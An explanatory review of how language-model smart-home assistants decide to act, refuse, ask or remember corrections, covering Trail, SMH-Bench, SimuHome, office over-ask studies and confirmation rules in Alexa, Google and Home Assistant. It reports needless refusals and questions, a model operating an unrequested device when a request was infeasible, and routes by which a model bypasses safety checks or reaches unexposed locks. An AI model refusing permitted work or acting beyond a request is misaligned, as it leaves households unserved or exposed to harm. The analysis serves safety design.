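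A feasibility check can also remove impossible options before the software applies the cutoff. *LBAP* (2024) describes an early successor to KnowNo that combines the model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. In tests by Ivanova and colleagues, this method was no better than KnowNo at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. That makes sense, because when the ceramic mug and the glass mug are both in the kitchen, both options are feasible and only the user knows which one they want.

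### When a person does the work

Verbal correction is enough when the plan is at fault. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a robot that derives a plan from one video of a person doing a task. The user reads the whole plan in plain language, asks for changes before the robot moves, and can restore the previous version if a change makes the plan worse. But if the robot has dropped a bottle and can no longer see it, verbal correction alone is not enough to recover it.

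For such cases, *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a person control the robot remotely. When an action fails, the model decides whether to try again or request help. If it requests help, an operator steers the robot and then reports the result in words, for example that the towel is now on top of the second robot. The model uses the report to replan the remaining steps. Without the report, it might keep looking for a towel that is no longer on the floor.

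Twelve participants each had 25 minutes to collect six pieces of rubbish with two robots. On average, the robots delivered 1.6 pieces when the participant helped on request, 2.7 when the participant steered them throughout, and none when they worked alone. On their own, they often repeated the same search, sometimes without detecting that they had dropped the object. The comparison doesn't show how much the report contributed, because the researchers didn't test physical help without the report. All participants used the three systems in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

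A smart home needs the same kind of update, even without a robot. If the front-door bolt jams and a resident turns the key by hand, the assistant should remove the lock command from its plan instead of trying again. A smart lock may report its new position, but the resident would have to tell the assistant that they had closed an ordinary window.

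## Trail: refusing when unsure and remembering corrections

Trail, which Masood and colleagues presented in November 2026, refuses when it is unsure, whereas KnowNo asks the user a question. Trail runs on a small model inside the home. The model only chooses among the rooms, devices and operations in the device registry, and never writes a command itself. If it picks the wrong device, the user can correct it in a sentence, and Trail applies the correction to later requests too.

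### Choosing from the registry

Masood and colleagues began with the mistakes of three small Qwen2.5 models in their four-device example home. Asked to turn on the living room light at 40 and make the room two degrees cooler, all three turned on the light but left out the 40. For "good night, secure the front door", the two smaller models wrote malformed commands, and the largest wrote two valid ones that unlocked the door and then locked it.

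All three models also responded to "turn off the light" by turning off the living room light. Masood and colleagues count only a refusal as correct, because the home has two lights. But their sample prompt lists the living room light as already off and the balcony light as on. A system using Jin and colleagues' approach would turn off the balcony light without asking.

Trail uses a decision model, which is a language model that scores a fixed list of options instead of writing text. For "dim the living room light to 40", the software has the model choose the room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device. In a home with 10 rooms, 5 devices per room and 4 operations per device, the model scores 19 options over three steps instead of 200 commands at once. It cannot choose a device the home doesn't have, such as an air conditioner in a bedroom without one.

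Ordinary software handles any number in the request. It reads the 40 directly and works out "two degrees cooler" from the current temperature. It refuses a brightness of 150 instead of lowering it to 100. The model chooses a value only when the user gives no number, as in "make it a bit warmer".

### Three probabilities and one threshold

Each of the three questions also has a "none" option, in case nothing on the list fits. Trail always continues with the most likely real option, even if "none" scores higher. It then multiplies the probabilities of the chosen room, device and operation, and refuses if the product is below 0.27. The table shows an example with invented probabilities.

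| Request | Room | Device | Operation | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dim the living room light to 40" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Act |
| "Turn on the bedroom air conditioner" (missing) | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.09 | Refuse |
| "Turn off the light", two lamps tied, nothing on "none" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Act |
| "Turn off the light", two lamps tied, 0.60 on "none" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 | Refuse |

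In the third row, Trail acts even though its probabilities don't indicate which lamp the user means. With these probabilities for the device and operation, it refuses a two-way tie only if "none" receives more than about 40% of the probability. A three-way tie would also pass, with a product of 0.30. Trail can act even when "none" is the most likely answer. For example, if "none" gets 0.6 and one room gets 0.4, the product is 0.36, which passes.

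Trail refused "turn off the light" in the example home. It may not do so reliably, because the refusals in its training data came from HomeBench requests for a missing device or function, not from requests that could refer to either of two devices.

Tests of other decision models also suggest caution. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three of them lists containing five identical copies of a correct answer. On average, the most likely copy scored 17 to 79 percentage points higher than the least likely, depending on the model and dataset. Two models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases. A tie between two lamps could therefore look like a clear preference because one comes first in the list.

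The "none" option was also unreliable when the wrong answers looked plausible. Munot's models chose it in at least 93% of lists filled with random wrong answers, but in only 7% to 37% of lists of legal articles that did not apply to a case. If a user asks for an air conditioner that the home doesn't have, the living room thermostat is a plausible wrong answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that an explicit "none of these" option was chosen in only a quarter of the cases where it was correct, though it was rarely chosen where it was wrong.

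### The same threshold for lamps and locks

Trail applies the same threshold of 0.27 to every device. Under the expected-cost rule, with refusals in place of questions, this threshold makes sense when a wrong action is about 1.4 times as bad as a refusal. That may be reasonable for a lamp, but the lock in the earlier example needed a threshold of 0.99.

The way Masood and colleagues score Trail may explain the low threshold. They count a wrong command and a needless refusal as equally bad, so guessing scores better than refusing whenever the home can do what the user asked. They chose the threshold of 0.27 using a separate set of requests, but don't state what they optimised. Storing a threshold for each operation in the registry would be a simple improvement, since unlocking a door could then require more confidence than locking it.

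A household couldn't safely copy those thresholds to another model, though. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 2.6% to more than 26% across decision models. In one example from *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026), correcting the probability reported by a model called Jev reduces it from 0.632 to about 0.40. If a mistake carries a loss of 100 and handing the decision to a person carries a loss of 45, the correction raises the expected loss from acting on the proposal from 36.8 to 60, so handing it over becomes the better choice. Still, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that withholding Jev's least confident answers steadily improved accuracy, which supports refusing when confidence is low.

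The product also leaves out the value of a setting. For "make it a bit warmer" at 21°C, Trail set the thermostat to 26°C, while Masood and colleagues consider 22°C correct. The three small models chose 24°C, 22°C and 22°C. Trail's confidence that the user meant the thermostat may have been justified, but it doesn't measure whether the chosen temperature fits the request, so no threshold on the product would catch this mistake.

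When the product is too low, Trail refuses without asking a question, so the user has to work out what to change. This is unnecessary when two lamps are tied, because the system already has both names and could ask "Living room or balcony?" A better rule would be to refuse when most of the probability is on "none" and ask when it is split among several real devices. Yuan and colleagues' robot makes a similar distinction.

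Trail asks the user questions in only two situations, both involving its memory. It asks when the user wants it to remember something but it can't identify the necessary information, and when a request matches the saved names of several devices.

### "No, I meant the store room light"

Suppose someone says "set the pantry lamp to 30", and Trail dims the kitchen light because the registry has no pantry. The user replies, "No, I meant the store room light."

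The model first classifies this reply as a request for immediate action, something for Trail to remember, or a revision. Trail sends the reply to its memory system only if the last two options have a combined probability of at least 0.74. The model then classifies the reply as a correction rather than a preference, a nickname or a request to forget something.

Next, the model finds the store room light in the registry and picks out "the pantry lamp" as the words in the earlier request that referred to a device. Trail links those words to the store room light and reruns the request, which sets the light to 30. If the user says "turn off the pantry lamp" a week later, the saved link identifies the device, and the model only has to choose the operation.

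Masood and colleagues describe no step that undoes the first command, so the kitchen light stays at 30. This is a minor nuisance with lamps, but if Trail unlocked the wrong door, the correction would unlock the right one and leave both unlocked. This type of correction also applies only when Trail picks the wrong device, so "No, I meant 22 degrees" would have to count as a new command.

Preferences work more narrowly. If a user says "I like the bedroom light at 40 when I'm reading", Trail stores the value, the device and the situation. It uses the 40 only when a later request concerns that light's brightness, mentions reading and gives no value. A stored preference therefore can't add a device to a plan, whereas the corrections that Yu and colleagues save in IoTGPT's task memory can.

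A user can remove a link by saying "forget the pantry lamp". If a request to forget mentions no saved name, Trail removes the preferences for the device it identifies. "Forget what I said about the bedroom light" could therefore erase both the usual brightness and the reading brightness. A user also has to suspect that a link exists before asking Trail to forget it.

### Results in familiar and changed homes

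Masood and colleagues compared Trail with a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained to write commands. Trail's decision model is also based on Qwen3.5-4B. They counted a response as correct only if every command or refusal in it was right.

| Test | Trail | Trained command writer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar homes, all requests | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Familiar homes, requests that state only a goal | 70.3% | 77.1% |
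| Changed homes | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| Requests that need memory | 75.6% | 42.5% (with the full conversation) |

The familiar homes came from HomeBench, and GPT-5 reworded many of the requests. Trail got 99.4% of the requests right in their original wording, but only 70.3% of those such as "It is too bright in the kitchen", which name neither a device nor an action. A rival system that looks up similar past requests got 79.5% of these indirect requests right.

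Trail's advantage in changed homes comes almost entirely from three of the nine types of change. When the home's description left out necessary information, so that refusal was the right answer, Trail was correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the command writer. When the request was to change a setting by a stated amount, such as raising it by 20, Trail was correct 99.5% of the time and the command writer 47%; Trail benefits here from leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. Trail was also more accurate with unfamiliar command formats. In 20 newly invented homes, which included unfamiliar types of device, Trail was correct 68.5% of the time and the command writer 67%.

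These scores don't separate wrong commands from needless refusals, so they can't show how often Trail would irritate a household by refusing requests it could carry out. HomeBench's high share of impossible commands probably also makes refusal look more useful than it would be in an ordinary home.

For the memory test, Masood and colleagues created 100 conversations, one per home, and added 2,895 turns involving preferences, nicknames, corrections and follow-ups such as "turn it off". Memory raised Trail's accuracy on the added turns from 27.7% to 75.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary requests barely changed (87.2% to 87.0%).

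Neither the main results nor the appendix gives a separate score for corrections. Trail could be good at follow-ups and much worse at corrections, and readers couldn't tell from the combined score. The corrections in the test were also unusually simple. The user started with a phrase that matched no device, named the intended device and later used the same phrase again. The test included no mistaken corrections and none that the user meant to apply only once.

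### When the stored correction is wrong

A wrongly stored correction can cause the same mistake every time the user repeats a phrase. Suppose the user originally said "turn on the light by the shelves" and the model saves only "the light" as a name for the store room light. "Turn off the light" now matches a saved name, so Trail no longer has to choose between the lights. It would turn off the store room light even when the user was in the bedroom and wanted that light off.

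The confidence threshold probably wouldn't help if a saved name is linked to the wrong device. With a saved name, Trail makes one choice instead of three, so the uncertainty about the room and device disappears. Its confidence could therefore be higher with a wrong link than with no link.

Research on general assistants shows how such errors can persist. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) changed facts in an assistant's memory to plausible wrong values. The assistant then answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% after harmless edits to the same records. In 97% of the wrong answers, it cited the false record as evidence. False records did the most harm when no other record held the right fact, and a household nickname is likely to have only one record. When asked to check its own answers without feedback, the assistant found nothing wrong in two thirds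 of these cases.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing an assistant's memory did more to stop errors from spreading than repairing the later questions they affected. If a Trail user corrects the same phrase again and the system keeps both the old and new links to devices, the phrase will match two devices and Trail will ask which one the user means. Asking would be a reasonable way to recover, but Masood and colleagues don't explain whether a new link replaces the old one.

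A system must also recognise when not to use or change its memory. *Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the logs of real smart-home users, including 53 requests for which the assistant should do neither. The researchers' 8-billion-parameter model handled 68% of these correctly, compared with about 75% of requests that needed memory. In a month-long trial with real users, their training method raised the rate of completed tasks by 1.34%. The researchers also noticed fewer memory errors but don't give a figure.

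Trail could reduce the risk by asking for confirmation before saving a link, for example "Should 'the pantry lamp' always mean the store room light?" Suppose one link in ten is wrong and turning on the wrong lamp is as annoying as answering two questions. Confirmation is then worthwhile if a wrong link would otherwise turn on the wrong lamp more than five times, which is unlikely if the lamp is in plain view. If the link concerns a lock and a mistake is as bad as answering 100 questions, confirmation is worthwhile even if the link is used only once.

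### The same words from different people

One person's correction may be wrong for somebody else in the home. If a father calls the hallway light "the front light" and his daughter uses the same name for the porch light, each link between name and light is right only for the person who made it. Trail stores memories separately for each user, which should solve this problem if it can identify the speaker. Masood and colleagues don't describe how it would do so, and each of their test conversations has only one user.

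*PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test in which some conversations involve simulated households of three people with different preferences. In others, one person's preferences depend on conditions in the home. Each conversation contains four requests that become less and less specific. The first might ask the assistant to set the bedroom air conditioner to 26°C at 10 p.m., and the last might only ask it to "take care of" the air conditioner.

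The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right operation when it could look up similar past requests.

| What the request leaves out | Different people | Changing conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 92% |
| The room | 93% | 88% |
| The room, operation and value | 76% | 61% |
| Almost everything except the device | 56% | 51% |

Without access to past requests, GPT-4o got less than 2% of the least specific requests right, so memory is essential for these. Even with memory, it failed on almost half. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can tell whose idea of comfort applies if it doesn't know who is speaking.

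The results for changing conditions suggest that separate memories for each person aren't enough. For example, someone may want the dehumidifier at 100 only when it rains. Masood and colleagues describe Trail as looking for the stored situation in the user's words, so a person who asks for "my usual" during a storm might have to mention the rain.

Storing more information doesn't necessarily help either. When Shan and colleagues added 5 to 20 irrelevant requests to the assistants' memories, accuracy generally fell as commands became less specific. In the 100 mistakes they examined from a smaller model, it had ignored the relevant history in 38, omitted the room or chosen the wrong one in 39, and left out values or given incorrect ones in 23.

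Some of these mistakes would hardly matter in a home, such as setting the air conditioner to turn on at 7:00 instead of 7:13. The households are also artificial, because each combines three randomly chosen fictional people whose requests GPT-4o wrote. Real families share some names for things and disagree about others. When a user corrects Trail, it could ask whether the new name is for everyone or only for that person. For a door, it should also check that the name doesn't already mean a different door to someone else.

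## SMH-Bench and other tests of when models ask

Researchers have to decide whether a home assistant should have asked a question before they can score it. They usually start with a complete request, such as heating lunch in the oven for five minutes, and remove one detail. If nothing in the home or the earlier conversation supplies that detail, the assistant should ask for it. Older tests avoid the problem by accepting only commands and refusals as responses.

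### Refusing impossible requests

HomeBench is the best-known test of this older kind. Jin and colleagues used it to test DS-IA, and Masood and colleagues adapted it for Trail. Li and colleagues built HomeBench from 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. They listed possible and impossible commands and had GPT-3.5 phrase them as more than 170,000 user requests. Each request involves one or more devices, and requests for several devices can be entirely possible, entirely impossible or mixed. The model has to write the exact commands, replacing any that the home can't carry out with an error marker.

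GPT-4o scored 0.0% on multi-device requests in which every operation was impossible. This score probably understates its ability, because it correctly refused 79.07% of impossible single commands. On a second measure, which gives credit for individual operations, it scored 55.19% on the same requests. A model that detected every problem but wrote one error marker per request, instead of one per operation, would score 0% on the first measure and about 61% on the second. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 61.86%, or 60 of the 97 such test requests.

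Refusal scores can also improve for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues tried shortening the prompt to the rooms that seemed most relevant. In about three-quarters of single-device requests, the shortened prompt left out all the useful information. Accuracy fell on valid requests and rose on invalid ones. A model with no information about the bedroom lamp will refuse to turn it on, which is correct only if the lamp doesn't exist.

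*SimuHome* makes such a bias easier to see. Its 600 requests include 50 feasible and 50 infeasible ones for each of six types. For most requests, the model also has to look up the room before acting, so it gets no credit for a lucky guess. Software checks whether the home ends up in the right state. For infeasible requests, a language model judges whether the assistant explained the obstacle. The table shows results for five of the six types, with feasible requests first.

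| Request | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control a named device | 84% / 88% | 86% / 92% |
| Respond to a complaint such as "It feels sticky" | 44% / 44% | 80% / 50% |
| Act at a set time | 50% / 12% | 60% / 100% |
| Act when a device finishes | 46% / 34% | 72% / 92% |
| Coordinate two running devices | 34% / 32% | 56% / 44% |

Some infeasible requests contain contradictory times. For example, a user says it is 6 p.m. when it isn't, and asks for the light in five minutes, at 6:05. GPT-5.1 handled all 50 such requests correctly. The judge accepts either a refusal or a clarifying question for these requests, so the score doesn't show which GPT-5.1 gave.

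Models don't always report the problems they detect. When someone wanted a warmer kitchen but the kitchen had no heat pump, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room. The researchers classified 23 of GPT-4.1's 28 failures on infeasible complaints as cases like this, where the model detects the obstacle but doesn't respond to it properly.

They also let GPT-4.1 put questions to a simulated user, and encouraged it to do so in the prompt. Its success on feasible complaints rose only from 44% to 50%, and it asked a question in just 10 of the 28 cases it had failed before. The researchers blame its inability to recognise ambiguity, but they attributed only 3 of the 28 failures to a misunderstood goal. Another nine disappeared when they waited three seconds before measuring the result, because GPT-4.1 had dimmed the lights gradually. No question would have helped with those nine, so the experiment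 is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 asks too few questions.

### When SMH-Bench expects a question

*SMH-Bench*, released in June 2026 by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, directly scores models on asking clarifying questions. It contains 1,100 tasks in seven categories, including 150 ambiguous requests. GPT-5 wrote the tasks to fit the state of a simulated home. Software then checked that the expected commands worked and that the ambiguous requests needed clarification, and human reviewers checked the remaining tasks.

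Two of the tasks show the difference:

| | Question needed | No question needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Use the oven to heat up my lunch." | Set the west kitchen's water heater to 45 degrees |
| Missing information | Cooking time | None |
| Right response | Ask how long | Set the temperature |
| Final state | After the user answers "five minutes", the oven reheats the food for 300 seconds | The heater's target temperature is 45 degrees |

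A second copy of GPT-5 judges the wording of each question. It receives the request, a summary of the home and the conversation so far. A question passes if it asks for important missing information, such as the device, the action or the time. It fails if it is as broad as "What do you want to do?", if the answer is already available, or if the request was clear enough to carry out. The judge agreed with human experts on 98% of 200 sampled cases, but this figure combines clarifying questions with answers to factual queries.

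These rules depend on whether information is missing, not on how risky the command is. If a user clearly asks to unlock the front door, the confirmation "Unlock the front door?" would count as a needless question. It could still be worth asking under the expected-cost rule, because the system may have misheard "lock" as "unlock". A model tuned to do well on *SMH-Bench* might therefore learn to skip confirmations for risky commands, where they matter most.

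Some expected answers are also debatable. For "I am going to rest for a while", the expected answer is to play light music, but plenty of people would prefer silence.

For tasks that change the home, software compares the home's final state with the expected one and fails the model if any unrelated device has changed. IoTGPT would fail this check for locking a door without being asked, although that didn't count against its success rate. But this check would miss a door that the model unlocked by mistake and then locked again.

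*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate phones, distinguishes necessary from unnecessary questions more carefully. It separates details that the assistant could find in the user's history from details that only the user can supply. By default, the best assistant asked for only 44.3% of the second kind. Adding a step for asking questions raised this share and the rate of completed tasks, but more of the questions were unnecessary.

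### One answer or several steps

*SMH-Bench* tests each model in two ways. In the first, the model receives a full description of the home and answers at once, without access to the simulated home. In the second, it starts with only a list of rooms and devices, then looks up their states and functions, runs commands in the simulated home and sees the results.

The table shows success on the 150 ambiguous requests in each setting. The last two columns count mistakes about whether to ask, across all 1,100 tasks, when the model had to answer at once.

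| Model | Answering at once | With the simulated home | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% | 14 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3% | 85.3% | 85 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 60 | 25 |

Access to the simulated home improved the scores of 12 of the 13 models on ambiguous requests. Extra information can't explain this, because the models already had the full description when they answered at once. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's improvement probably came from asking questions it had previously failed to ask. It failed 58 ambiguous requests when it answered at once, and in up to 46 of them it acted instead of asking. With the simulated home, it failed only 13. Its score on simple, explicit commands also rose slightly, from 90.7% to 93.3%, so it hadn't simply started asking about everything.

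The counts also show differences that an overall score does not. When both models answered immediately, GPT-5.4 asked 46 more needless questions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and missed 21 fewer necessary ones. On these mistakes alone, GPT-5.4 is the better choice only if a missed question is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless one, which is easily the case for an oven but often not for a lamp.

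*SMH-Bench* doesn't report how many tasks needed a question, but its counts put rough limits on the under-ask and over-ask rates. If all such tasks are among the 150 ambiguous ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an under-ask rate of at least 31% and an over-ask rate of at most 1.5%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were at least 17% and at most 6.3%. The paper gives no similar counts for models with access to the simulated home.

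Published results for newer models are scarce. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B together with the software that manages its prompts and tools. The trained model beat GLM-5.3 by 4.90 percentage points on HomeBench's valid multi-device requests, equivalent to 12 of the 245 requests in the original test set. This comparison leaves out impossible requests and clarifying questions, so it can only show that the model controls devices better.

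### Schedules, revisions and larger homes

Models scored lower on scheduling than on ambiguous requests. In one scheduling task, the user wants the vacuum to start at 2 p.m. every day if the kitchen is above 35 degrees, and the model has to get both the trigger and the action right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score when answering at once, 70.7%, but its score fell to 64.0% when it used the simulated home. GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.3% to 49.3%. *SMH-Bench* attributes such losses to mistakes that build up over several steps.

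One case shows how hard it is to decide whether a question is needless. A user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on whenever sensors in certain areas detected a person. The model found that only some of the sensors were available, asked the user to confirm, and never created the rule. The test counted this as a failure. In a real home, it may be better to mention a missing sensor than to create a rule that leaves part of the stairs dark.

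Scheduled commands also give the model less chance to correct itself. In *SimuHome*, GPT-4.1 received confirmation that a schedule existed, but no warning if its commands would fail later. When the researchers told it to review its own schedules, it fixed 0% to 18.5% of the failures, depending on the type of schedule. When it received an alert at the scheduled time that a device was in the wrong state, it fixed 56% to 67%. Households could benefit from the same kind of alert, especially for heating or locks scheduled to operate overnight.

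Models did better on conversations with several turns. In one task, a user has changed the direction of a bedroom fan, then says to leave that room alone and turn on the fan in the boy's room. To pass, the model has to restore the first fan and turn on the second. Masood and colleagues describe no such undo step for Trail. With the simulated home, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85.0% on this category. The category also includes easier follow-ups such as "Turn on the speaker too", so the scores may overstate how well the models handle corrections.

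All the models in the next table did worse in larger homes. The scores cover all seven categories, with access to the simulated home.

| Model | Small homes, 5.5 devices on average | Medium homes, 35 on average | Large home, 135 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.6% | 68.8% | 57.7% |
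| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.8% | 48.8% | 44.5% |

Scores fell most for requests that involve several devices, where DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 80.8% in small homes to 14.0% in the large one. Ambiguous requests didn't always follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 28 of the 30 in the large home when it could look things up, but only 15 when it answered immediately. All the large-home tasks use the same 31-room house, so an unusual layout or confusing device names could have affected all the large-home scores.

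### Interrupting a robot

A user may also want to correct a system before it has finished. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this at Toshiba with a virtual household robot. Four of the researchers typed 484 instructions for tasks such as making coffee and washing dishes. The software paused after each action so that they could interrupt.

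In one case, the robot had picked up an egg to put it on the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The model's new plan began by picking up the egg, which the robot was already holding. The user had to remove that step by hand.

The researchers then tested GPT-5-mini and the small model Qwen3-4B on the instructions, with ten similar examples in each prompt:

| When the user gave the instruction | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B |
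|---|---|---|
| After the robot had finished successfully | 74% | 71% |
| During a task, after a successful action | 50% | 50% |
| During a task, after a failed action | 42% | 30% |

These scores are rough because each of the last two groups had fewer than 40 instructions and the model had to match the expected actions exactly. Even when the prompt contained the answer, GPT-5-mini matched it only 88% of the time. The scoring also gave no credit for a question such as "Which cup?"

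Still, accuracy was much higher when software filled in the rest of an interrupted plan. If a user interrupts a coffee-making task to have a dirty cup washed, the model can write the washing steps and then a marker meaning "continue", which ordinary software replaces with the rest of the old plan. When the model had to write out the remaining steps itself, accuracy after a successful action fell from 50% to 24% for GPT-5-mini and to 21% for Qwen3-4B. A home assistant could use the same method when someone changes part of a bedtime routine, to reduce the risk of losing the command to lock the door.

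### Rates from office software

None of these home tests reports over-ask and under-ask rates. Chen and colleagues report both rates for Safety Sentry, but they tested it on office systems such as team chat, file sharing and password management.

| Model | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.52% | 14.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.48% | 16.39% |
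| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.70% | 29.51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.33% | 27.46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.52% | 44.26% |

Safety Sentry had an advantage because it was trained on 7,767 labelled examples, most of them from the same kinds of tasks as the test, while the other models received only instructions. On an email service absent from its training, its over-ask rate rose to 16.49% and its under-ask rate to 7.69%. Moving from email to door locks would be a much larger change than moving to that email service.

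The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are a more direct reason for caution, because both models were tested on the office test and *SMH-Bench*. In the office test, GPT-5.4 missed necessary questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in *SMH-Bench*, when both had to answer at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed almost twice as many as GPT-5.4. The tests use different prompts and different reasons for asking, and a model's tendency to ask seems to depend heavily on both.

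The share of needless questions also depends on how many requests call for a question. In the office test, 34% of the actions did. If only 2% of commands in a home did, and the system should carry out the rest, more than 70% of Safety Sentry's questions would be needless even at its best rates.

### Annoyance, careless approval and unequal harm

*SMH-Bench* penalises needless questions but not necessary ones. A model can ask a necessary question about cooking time without penalty, even if the user has already left the kitchen. The benchmark doesn't penalise delay either, although a user who complains about a dark room could turn on the lamp themselves while waiting for a slow model. *SimuHome* reports that GPT-5.1 took an average of 109 seconds to deal with a feasible complaint, compared with 24 seconds for GPT-4.1.

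*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) has a better way to study annoyance, although its tasks involve images rather than homes. It tests assistants with patient and impatient simulated users, limits the number of questions, and repeats the test with real people. A home version could compare someone cooking dinner with someone relaxing on the sofa.

The scoring also doesn't measure whether a question leads to a good decision. Under Chen and colleagues' measures, a system succeeds as soon as it asks about an action that needs approval, whatever the user would have answered. Yet they warn that routine interruptions can train people to approve the most important alerts without checking them. In a small example of mistaken approval from the Toshiba study, researchers confirmed or corrected each plan before the robot carried it out, and a later check found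 that they had sometimes overlooked the model's mistakes. A tired resident would probably overlook more, since the researchers had trained on the robot and were collecting corrections.

Every task in *SMH-Bench* counts equally, whether the user wants to rename a temperature sensor or lock the parents' bedroom door. Two models could therefore both score 85% but pose very different risks. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), which adds images and sound to SimuHome's simulator, scores whether a model found the right device separately from whether it achieved the goal. A household choosing a system would also need separate scores for locks, ovens and heating.

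Finally, researchers or language models wrote the requests in all these tests. Ambiguous requests make up 14% of *SMH-Bench* because its designers chose that share. Logs from real homes could show how often people leave out something important, and how often they would rather correct a wrong guess than answer a question.

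## Home Assistant, Alexa, Google Home and Siri: confirmation in products

The assistants already in people's homes mostly use the type of device to determine whether to ask for confirmation. Unlocking a door by voice usually requires a spoken code, however clear the request, while turning on a lamp requires no confirmation. This is a crude version of the expected-cost rule because it accounts for the harm a wrong command could do, but not for how likely the command is to be wrong.

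### Codes for doors and alarms

Amazon leaves voice unlocking off until the owner enables it. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports wrote that the owner had to re-enter their Amazon email address and password in the Alexa app, choose a code, and say it every time they unlocked the door by voice. Three wrong codes turned the feature off again, according to iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018). Both articles are much older than Alexa+, so they are better evidence of where the rule came from than of what Alexa+ does today. A support page from the lock maker eufy, *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa or Google Voice*, also describes a four-digit code for Alexa.

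The code stops a stranger from unlocking the door by shouting through the letterbox, and it also serves as a confirmation. If Alexa hears "lock the back door" as "unlock the back door", the unexpected request for a code alerts the resident to the mistake. The code is less useful when the system has picked the wrong door, because if two doors share a code, a resident who recites it may approve either one. Everyone in the room also hears the code, and the lock maker Schlage (2023) recommends changing it regularly.

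Schlage also says that Alexa routines, which run several commands together, can include unlocking. A routine may start at a set time, when nobody is there to say a code, so a household should test what happens before adding a door to a routine.

Google's assistant has a similar rule for devices it controls through Home Assistant. *Google Assistant configuration*, from Nabu Casa, the company that runs the paid link between the two, states that Google Assistant can't open a "secure device" until the household has set a code. A user quoted the rest of the rule in the forum thread *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*. The rule covers locks, alarm panels, garage doors and other doors. Closing or locking them needs no code, and the owner can also let the alarm arm without one. Because the code is a setting in Home Assistant, the rule should hold whichever Google model interprets the request, including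 Gemini for Home.

This list protects a home better against burglars than against fire. It leaves out boilers and heaters that Home Assistant treats as plain switches, as well as commands to turn on every light. Closing a garage door needs no code, even if a bicycle is in the way.

### What the model can reach

Home Assistant's own voice assistant relies less on codes. Its main protection is the owner's list of devices exposed to voice assistants. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* includes locking and unlocking doors among the assistant's ordinary commands, along with dimming lights and playing music.

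Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* recommends exposing as few devices as possible to the assistant, mainly because a long list slows it down and makes each request to a language model more expensive. According to the page, the list is empty until the owner adds something. However, one user reported in *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* that more than 300 items were exposed by default. That installation may be unusual, but checking the list takes only a few minutes.

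The developers also limited what a model can do with the exposed devices. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* explains that when they first let language models control the home, in June 2024, they chose the smallest of Home Assistant's programming interfaces. Through it, a model can control devices and answer questions about them, but it can't create automations or manage the system. A model can still make serious mistakes with this interface. Home Assistant's standard instructions tell it to lock a door with the tool that turns things on and unlock it with the tool that turns things off, so a model that confuses the two would leave a door unlocked when asked to lock it.

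In late 2026, Home Assistant first compares each spoken request with the household's own sentence triggers, which are phrases that start an automation. If one matches, the automation runs and the model doesn't receive the request. But according to Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, which covers the connection to Claude models, sentence triggers don't run when the user is answering a follow-up question from the model. For example, a household might have a trigger for "turn on the boiler" that includes a safety check. If the model asks "Anything else?" and the user replies "turn on the boiler", the request goes straight to the model and skips the check.

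Owners can also turn off the default setting that lets the non-AI assistant try commands first. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* recommends keeping it on for people who want their lights to come on quickly. Sending everything to the model suits people who want it to stay in character, for example as Santa Claus.

Limiting which devices are exposed offers much less protection when the owner connects an outside AI app, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools for such apps. One controls only exposed devices. The other, available only to administrators, can read everything in the system and perform any action. The main connection offers both by default, so an administrator could give an outside app access to a front-door lock they had chosen not to expose. A read-only setting prevents the app from changing anything,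 but it is off by default.

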